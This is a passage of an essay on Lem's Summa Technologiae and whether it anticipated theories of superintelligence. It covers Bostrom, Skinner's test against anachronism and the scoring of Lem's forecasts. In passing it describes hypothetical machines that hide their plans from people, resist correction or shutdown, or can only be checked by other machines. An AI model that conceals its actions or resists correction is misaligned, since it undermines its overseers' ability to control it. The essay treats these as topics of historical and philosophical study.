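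But Trurl's machine is stupid, stubborn and easily offended, almost the reverse of Bostrom's paperclip maker, which is extremely competent and bears no grudges. Two of the other stories are much closer to Bostrom's. In one, Trurl's machine can make anything that begins with the letter n. Asked to do nothing, it carries out the instruction in a way nobody meant, by removing things from the universe, and the gaps remain after it stops. In the other, an electronic poet writes so well and so much that, in Krzanowski and Polak's retelling, stars and galaxies become material for its verse. With paperclips in place of poems, this would nearly be Bostrom's story, but the two philosophers take from it a lesson about the value of human art.

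Krzanowski and Polak say in a footnote that Lem had said sixty years earlier what Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates were now saying about the risks of AI. This is the usual reading of Lem as a precursor, and his stories support it only loosely, because almost any machine can run amok in a fable. Chapter 4 of the *Summa* gives arguments about why people might lose control, and some of them contradict the fables, since Lem denies there that machines will turn on their makers. Krzanowski and Polak's references include *The Cyberiad* and *Superintelligence* but not the *Summa*.

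### Whether AI-risk writers cite the *Summa*

Bostrom apparently made no use of Lem in *Superintelligence*. Neither its bibliography nor its index has an entry for him. Bostrom does cite other older writers, including four items by I. J. Good and a 1960 article by Norbert Wiener on the moral and technical consequences of automation. He also cites science fiction by Isaac Asimov and Larry Niven. Timing may partly explain Lem's absence. Bostrom was still consulting web pages for the book in October 2013, but that was only five months after the first reviews of the English *Summa*, and most of his argument was presumably in place by then.

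Even so, Bostrom ran into one of the same difficulties as Lem. In a note on oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, he considers building a second system to inspect an oracle's answers and show people what would happen if they acted on them. To do this for every kind of answer, the second system would also have to be superintelligent, and people would then have to trust it instead of the oracle. In another note, he says that several systems that act on the world might disagree without any of them being wrong, because many courses of action may be almost equally good.

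Lem's board of overseers, which uses its own machines to check the planetary coordinator, gets stuck for much the same reasons. Bostrom could have thought of this without Lem, since both had read Wiener and anyone who thinks for long about checking a cleverer machine is likely to consider using another machine.

Three web searches found no posts about the *Summa* on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, two forums used by the AI-risk community. This is weak evidence of neglect, because the searches did not use the forums' own search tools, which are better at finding comments and passing mentions. They also did not cover recent news or the references in two other prominent books, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The searches may well have missed some discussions of the *Summa*, but even a short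 search should have found something if the book had become a standard reference in the field.

### A paper on personal identity

Two searches of a large archive of scientific preprints found only one paper that uses the *Summa*, a study of personal identity. Sienicki's *Algorithmic Idealism II* (2025) begins with chapter 6, on phantomatics. Sienicki presents Lem as rejecting the idea that each person has a fixed essence. In his account, Lem thinks individuality depends partly on technology and asks what would distinguish a person from a copy with the same memories and consciousness. He also credits Lem with warning that techniques for shaping personality could weaken people's autonomy, and connects this warning with present debates about AI, genetic engineering and surveillance.

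Sienicki then discusses the British philosopher Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* appeared twenty years after the *Summa*. Parfit imagines a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact replica elsewhere. He argues that it matters less whether the replica is strictly the same person than whether the traveller's memories, beliefs and character continue in it. Sienicki's own theory, algorithmic idealism, goes further by describing reality as a series of transitions between "self-states", patterns that contain everything an agent experiences at a given moment. Two instances of the same self-state count as the same self, so it is pointless to ask which is the original.

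This is a reasonable use of a part of the book that most writers on AI ignore. But Lem's raising the question of copies does not commit him to Sienicki's answer, and Sienicki gives readers little help in finding Lem's own. He attributes several short, quotable statements to Lem, with the Polish in footnotes but no page numbers. They are much tidier than Lem's usual prose, in which general claims usually come with an example or a joke, so it would be wise to look for them in the Polish text before quoting them as his.

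## Does reading it as an early theory of superintelligence distort it?

Anyone who recommends an old book selects some parts of it, so an incomplete account of the *Summa* is not necessarily a distorted one. The British historian of political thought Quentin Skinner applied a stricter test in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969), where he criticised historians who credit writers with ideas they could not have meant. One of his examples is Marsilius of Padua, who in the fourteenth century repeated some of Aristotle's remarks on the difference between a ruler who carries out laws and a people who make them. Modern scholars argued over whether Marsilius had founded the doctrine of the separation of powers. But that doctrine grew out of a theory about the fall of the Roman Republic that nobody put forward until about two hundred years after his death. Skinner thought that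 even the scholars who denied Marsilius the credit were confused, because they too assumed he was addressing a question he had never encountered.

According to the abstract of *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas*, historians forget that they cannot describe a person as doing something if that person could not have understood it as a description of what they were doing. We can test a reader's claim about the *Summa* by asking whether Lem, in the 1960s, would have recognised it as an account of what he was doing. A claim that passes may still be one-sided, but one that he could not have understood is a distortion. It seems fair to count any claim that he had explicitly rejected as a distortion too.

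Skinner was especially scornful of historians who praise one thinker for "anticipations" of another. He pointed out that Locke can hardly have intended to anticipate Berkeley's metaphysics. This objection fits Lem less well, because Lem did intend to anticipate technologies. But most of the theory that later writers built around superintelligence did not yet exist for him to contribute to. He would have understood the claim that he foresaw virtual reality, and later made it himself, but the claim that he had a theory of the singularity is closer to Skinner's example of Marsilius.

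Historians still argue about Skinner's essay. Blau's *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas and Beyond* collects thirteen chapters on it and a rejoinder by Skinner. In *Quentin Skinner's Revised Historical Contextualism*, Lamb borrows a distinction between a method, which is necessary for interpreting a text correctly, and a heuristic, which only tends to help. Skinner's test is much easier to defend as a heuristic, and a heuristic is enough to catch mistakes about Lem.

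### Whether Lem was first

Earlier writers in English had put forward most of the ideas that admirers say Lem had first. In a 1951 lecture, Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip people, and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Ashby published his design for an intelligence amplifier in 1956. In 1960 Wiener warned that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure it is the purpose they really want.

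The fourth is I. J. Good, who published an article in 1965 on an ultraintelligent machine that could design better machines. *Scientists in silico?* (McBride, 2017), an essay on whether AI will take over research, quotes the passage in which Good calls the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

Lem was ahead only of Good, by a year in print, and Good's article drew on talks from 1962 and 1963. The lead means even less because Lem's amplifiers do not design their successors. Lem comes nearest to that idea in chapter 2, where he borrows a ranking of systems from the French writer Pierre de Latil. The ranking starts with simple tools such as hammers, followed by machines that regulate themselves and then systems that can program themselves, including animals and people. Systems that can rebuild their own organization, as a species does when it evolves, rank higher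 still, and the highest can also choose what to build themselves from. Lem says technical evolution has all these freedoms. In the *Summa*, therefore, technology as a whole, with people inside it, rebuilds itself without limit, whereas Good had a single machine in mind.

Lem attributes these ideas to others. He writes that, as far as he knows, Ashby was the first to propose the intelligence amplifier as a realistic project. When he imagines a self-running steel mill ruining its competitors, he refers readers to a chapter Wiener had added to *Cybernetics* on the unpredictable results of such machines. Anyone who credits Lem with either idea contradicts him. The dates are also less certain than they look, because Lem must have revised "Doubts and Antinomies", the section where people lose control of their machines, after Good's article came out.

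The gramophone the size of a planet is a better candidate for a first, though only part of the idea was new. The preface to *Automata Studies*, the 1956 volume that contains Ashby's amplifier design, had already suggested a machine with a stored response to every possible input. Its writers were the Americans Claude Shannon and John McCarthy. In 1981, years after Lem described his version, the American philosopher Ned Block used nearly the same machine in a well-known objection to Turing's test. Block's machine converses by looking up stored replies. Lem added a series of ten thousand improved models, which turns the objection into an argument that consciousness comes in degrees.

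Similar claims of priority have been made for Lem in biology. Siewierski (2022), in *W kręgu eseistyki Stanisława Lema* ("In the Circle of Stanisław Lem's Essays"), says that Lem proposed the selfish gene hypothesis before Richard Dawkins's 1976 book. His evidence is a speech in *Golem XIV*, part of which Lem published in 1973. The dates are right, but Dawkins built on work by the biologists W. D. Hamilton and George C. Williams from the mid-1960s. Admirers tend to compare Lem with the famous later book and overlook the specialists who wrote before him or at the same time.

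The best defence of Lem's originality is how he combined ideas. He argues that a coming shortage of scientists will make machine intelligence necessary, and he proposes growing theories from molecules. None of the four writers does either in these works. The *Summa* is therefore unusual in its field, though it is not the earliest book on superintelligence.

### How much of the book is about machine intelligence

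The English edition has eight chapters and sixty titled sections. Chapter 4 has the most sections, but its fifteen are only a quarter of the total. The first three are about the growth of science, six are about machines that think or manage things, three are about belief and metaphysics, and the last three are about consciousness, information and control.

By a generous count, about twelve sections of the *Summa* concern machine minds. These include a section on the beliefs of electronic brains, the section "Information Farming", and two sections from chapter 8 whose titles mention consciousness and a machine. Only four concern machines that surpass human intellect, and in one of those Lem advises against building them. Sections vary in length, so these counts are a rough measure. Chapter 8, on the faults of evolution and the rebuilding of the body, has eleven sections, and chapter 3, on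 extraterrestrial civilizations, has ten, so a reader could present the *Summa* as a book about aliens on much the same evidence.

Majewski argues that the book's real subject is "autoevolution", the planned redesign of the human species. This reading has more support in the text, since it accounts for nearly all of chapter 8 and parts of chapters 2 and 6, but it too leaves out the aliens. Majewski finds significant similarities between Lem and later American writers who want to overcome the body's limits with technology, but calls the similarities accidental.

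Readers looking for superintelligence are likely to skip "Belief and Information", which follows Lem's rejection of ruling machines. It begins with induction, the habit of predicting the future from past experience. A dog salivates at the sound of a bell because food has always followed. Lem calls this a kind of belief, and says that anything that keeps itself stable must have beliefs, because it has to act on incomplete information as if it were complete. These beliefs can be wrong, as when a man who sees the stars come out every evening as he starts to make scrambled eggs concludes that one causes the other. Lem then discusses prayers against earthquakes, mystical experiences and hallucinogenic mushrooms. He thinks mystical states may be worth more to a person than any other experience, but that they contain no information about the world.

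The sections on belief help to explain why a very capable machine might still be unsafe to obey. If every regulator needs beliefs, a machine that runs an economy has them too, and it can be as wrong as the man with the eggs. More computing power would let it find more correlations but would not reveal which ones were accidental.

The book's unifying argument is about how a civilization could get knowledge that its members cannot produce themselves. Chapter 2 ends with the need for ever more powerful amplifiers of the intellect, chapter 4 explains that need, and chapter 7 and the conclusion offer a solution. The best case for putting machine intelligence at the centre is that it belongs to this argument, but it is one answer among others, and Lem preferred information farming.

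### What kind of danger Lem had in mind

Readers who say that the *Summa* warns of AI risk may mean several things. Lem's fear of machine rule is largely political and would apply even to a machine that worked perfectly. He expects a ruling machine to tend towards "cryptocracy", or government by hidden means. He also fears knowledge that people cannot understand, and a machine with no power could still pose that danger if people relied on its answers.

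The modern worry is mostly that a capable machine might pursue a goal its makers did not want, either because they specified their goal badly or because training produced a different one. The machine might then resist correction, since it could not reach its goal if people switched it off.

Lem understood the problem of badly specified goals in some detail. In "The Morality of Homeostats" he compares two regulators for a steel mill. One serves the mill alone, while the other also takes account of the workers and perhaps the competitors. The first would produce more efficiently, so a firm that chose the second would be at a disadvantage. A law could require every firm's regulator to protect the firm's workers, but Lem thinks the regulators might then do more harm to rival companies or to steelmakers abroad, because a regulator does not detect when its actions are harmful, or to whom.

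Lem also saw that a machine might have a reason to hide what it was doing. In his example of a fertility-reducing chemical, the regulator's plan works only if it stays secret, because people who knew about the chemical would drink from rivers and wells. A target for the birth rate is enough to give the machine this reason for secrecy, even without ill will. A present-day writer on AI risk would probably stay with this point and ask whether the machine would try to evade a rule against secrecy. Lem has the designers add such a rule, then shows that harm is possible even if the machine obeys it.

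The claim that Lem warned of AI risk passes Skinner's test if it means that a machine could do great harm while pursuing the goal people gave it. Lem would have recognised this danger, and he noted that Wiener had described it before him. The claim fails if it means that a superintelligence might turn against people, because Lem called the revolt of thinking machines an old satanic myth.

Lem's main example also lacks a superintelligence. He says the regulator cannot reason like a human, let alone a superhuman, and only looks for statistical connections. It causes harm because it has no information about genes, whereas Bostrom's paperclip maker has extensive knowledge but a goal that disregards human welfare. Giving the regulator information about genetics might have prevented the accident, while giving the paperclip maker more knowledge would make it more dangerous. Lem's planetary coordinator,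 whose calculations no person can check, is closer to a superintelligence, but even there people lose control by taking good advice too often.

### Scoring the predictions

Zylinska, Ings and others have listed what Lem got right. A fairer list would include some forecasts that they leave out.

| What Lem expected | What has happened so far |
|---|---|
| Engineers would learn from living things and redesign them | Biologists edit genes and build synthetic ones |
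| Finding information would become a problem in its own right | Billions of people depend on search engines |
| Machines would produce illusions that nobody could tell from reality | Headsets convince the eyes and ears for a while |
| People would use machines whose workings nobody fully understood | Neural networks fit this description fairly well |
| Such machines might come from chemistry or living cells | Engineers made them from electronic parts |
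| An artificial evolution of such machines would take at least hundreds of thousands of years | Automatic trial and error, of a different kind, took decades |
| Nobody would bother to make artificial people | Companies sell chatbot companions and humanoid robots |
| At its current pace, science would have a million journals by 2000 | There were some tens of thousands |
| Vehicles on air cushions would replace the car, whose last descendant might be a small lawnmower | Cars still have wheels |

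Some of these rows are unfair to Lem. The figure for journals extends a trend that he expected to break, and the lawnmower is at least partly a joke. Skinner warns that later scholars may take seriously jokes in old texts that contemporaries would have noticed at once. Other forecasts can hardly be wrong. For example, Lem reports that experts expected a small fusion reactor in the 1990s, "or even later".

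Correct predictions are easy to find in a book with so many conjectures. If it contained two hundred, each with a one-in-twenty chance of coming true, about ten would come true by luck, and Ings's list has only six items. McBride illustrates this kind of mistake with a boy who never misses because he shoots at the side of a barn and then draws a target around the hole. Readers do something similar when they start from present-day inventions and look for a precursor of each in Lem. Majewski adds that critics often praise Lem's accurate predictions so vaguely that it is hard to tell what they mean.

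A proper test would list all of Lem's forecasts before anyone looked at the results, and compare him with other forecasters of the time. An obvious comparison is the 1964 study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, published by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which panels of experts put dates on future inventions. Lem mostly avoided dates, which makes his forecasts harder to score.

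Lem would have objected to reading the book as an early theory of superintelligence. In his first chapter he retells part of a novel by the British writer Olaf Stapledon, in which Martians made of viruses that gather into intelligent clouds attack the Earth. After centuries of war that neither side wins, the viruses enter human heredity and a new species appears. Lem calls this a beautiful model of a historical event and says its probability is not very relevant, because he is "more interested in its structure".

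Lem uses "structure" to mean the way events lead to one another. A conflict that people expect to end in victory or defeat may instead change both sides until the original quarrel no longer makes sense. He applies this to the Cold War. A thinker of the 1930s, told that two hostile blocs would each be able to destroy the other, would have predicted either annihilation or disarmament, but neither had happened by 1964. Lem compares the world to a sick man who expects to recover or die soon and never considers that he may go on moaning into old age.

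Judging the *Summa* by the structures it describes is better than judging it by a list of gadgets, but it should still be possible to find Lem wrong. Readers learn nothing from a structure that fits every outcome. Lem's picture of the Cold War excluded a clear ending, yet the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and one of the two blocs was gone. He was perhaps half right, because the nuclear weapons remained.

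### Proofs too long to check by hand

One of Lem's forecasts is both structural and testable. He expected machines to produce knowledge that people could not follow and therefore, he argued, could not check. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics.

Proofs too long for anyone to read are older than modern AI. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. McBride reports that it took over 1,200 hours of computer time and came with 465 pages of microfiche, and quotes the complaint that a good proof is like a poem but this one was a telephone directory. The solution to a later problem fills a 200-terabyte file. For both problems, though, the computer mainly worked through a huge number of cases.

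The same is true of the proof of the Kepler conjecture, but mathematicians went further in checking it. In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal-sized balls fills space more densely than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson proved this with extensive computing, and the referees could not check all the calculations. The proof was published in 2006 and, as McBride notes, runs to more than 260 pages.

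Hales then led Flyspeck, a project to rewrite the whole argument so that software, mainly a program called HOL Light, could check every logical step. The team finished in 2014.

This somewhat supports the first half of Lem's forecast and counts against the second. The result rests on calculations too long for anyone to check by hand, yet people have very good reason to believe it. They need to understand the short statement of the theorem and trust the small core of the checking program, which verifies every step. Lem assumed that whoever checks a machine must be able to match it, but this is not true in mathematics.

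In Lem's fable, a king's sage keeps shortening a library and loses part of it each time. The fable does not fit mathematics well either, because a shorter proof establishes a theorem just as firmly as a longer one. But a reader can follow every line of a proof without understanding why the theorem is true, and a program that verifies each step does not supply that understanding.

Lem could still defend his dilemma outside mathematics. People had posed Kepler's question themselves and knew exactly what would count as an answer. A gnostic machine might offer a theory of society whose statement nobody could read, and no program could verify that the theory was true. A program could check the calculations in an economic plan, but not whether the plan would make people better off.

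### Lem on AI in later life

Lem died in 2006, after computers had become common but before neural networks succeeded. In the 1990s he was more impatient than alarmed. He named a 1996 essay collection after the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagines sitting in a locked room and answering questions in Chinese by following instructions, without understanding a word. He concludes that a computer doing the same would not understand Chinese either. Lem was thus still thinking about the question he had raised with his gramophone.

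Lem also still thought that engineers were copying the wrong thing. In a passage Siewierski quotes from *Sex Wars*, another 1990s collection, he complains that he had repeatedly called, as if in a desert, for scientists to imitate life as a technology. He then repeats the end of the *Summa* with a new list of what the language of heredity can make, including baobabs, crocodiles and algae. He had little respect for the Internet, according to Leś, although George Dyson was looking there for signs of a new intelligence.

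Siewierski finds Lem's late essays shorter than the early treatises and more definite in their conclusions. He thinks Lem saw science moving in the direction he had predicted and was often irritated by the primitive uses people made of it. Lem had also become more pessimistic about human beings. Zylinska quotes a 1994 interview in which he said that the kinds of ethics people had inherited were "all rapidly becoming impotent".

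These remarks contain little about superintelligence. The main exception is "Small Robots", a late essay in which Lem says that machines with a will of their own might resist people. Using it to explain chapter 4 would be a mistake, because Lem may have changed his mind about rebellious machines between the two. Skinner criticises historians who treat everything a writer produced as a single body of thought, and gives the example of Locke, who defended authoritarian government as a young man and later became a liberal.

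### The case for precursor readings

Lem himself encouraged people to read the *Summa* as a forerunner. He did so in "Thirty Years Later", and in 1991 he said that he would gladly publish an enlarged edition with his own commentary on the original text. Some readers accepted his case, including a writer in Electronic Book Review who found it quite convincing that he had anticipated virtual reality and agreed with his complaint that current writers had forgotten their predecessors. The article's argument is partly about who came first, but it dates the *Summa* to 1962, two years too early.

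An author's later wishes do not settle what he meant earlier, but the first chapter already expresses a similar attitude. Lem says there that anyone who wants to laugh at a prophecy need only put a believable picture of tomorrow in a drawer for a few years, and he knew that his readers would eventually do this to him.

Lamb offers a more general defence, that if a writer meant an argument to apply beyond his own time, reading it that way respects his intention. Philosophers still discuss Hume's view of induction and draw on Locke's account of equality without treating either man as a contemporary. Lem's argument about checking a machine that can handle more than its checkers can is general in this way, because it does not depend on the computers of 1964. His figures for the growth of science and much of what he says about cybernetics are tied to their time.

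Precursor readings can also revive questions people have stopped asking. McBride, who does not discuss Lem, describes something very like Lem's information barrier. He notes that PubMed, a database of medical research, held over 25 million articles and was adding more than a hundred an hour, so no team could keep up with everything relevant to its work. He expects machines to do most or all scientific research eventually. Lem went on to ask what becomes of a society that takes advice it cannot judge, and whether knowledge could grow without any machine mind. A reader drawn to the *Summa* by its supposed prophecies might find these questions more useful than the prophecies.

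Even Skinner, who denied that old books can answer present-day questions and said that people must do their own thinking, believed that the past can show which of our arrangements are necessary and which are accidents. In the 1960s Lem thought hard about dangerous machines while dismissing the artificial person as a medieval myth and looking for the future of knowledge in chemistry. The habit of starting from a single artificial mind now seems natural, but it owes a good deal to what engineers happened to build.
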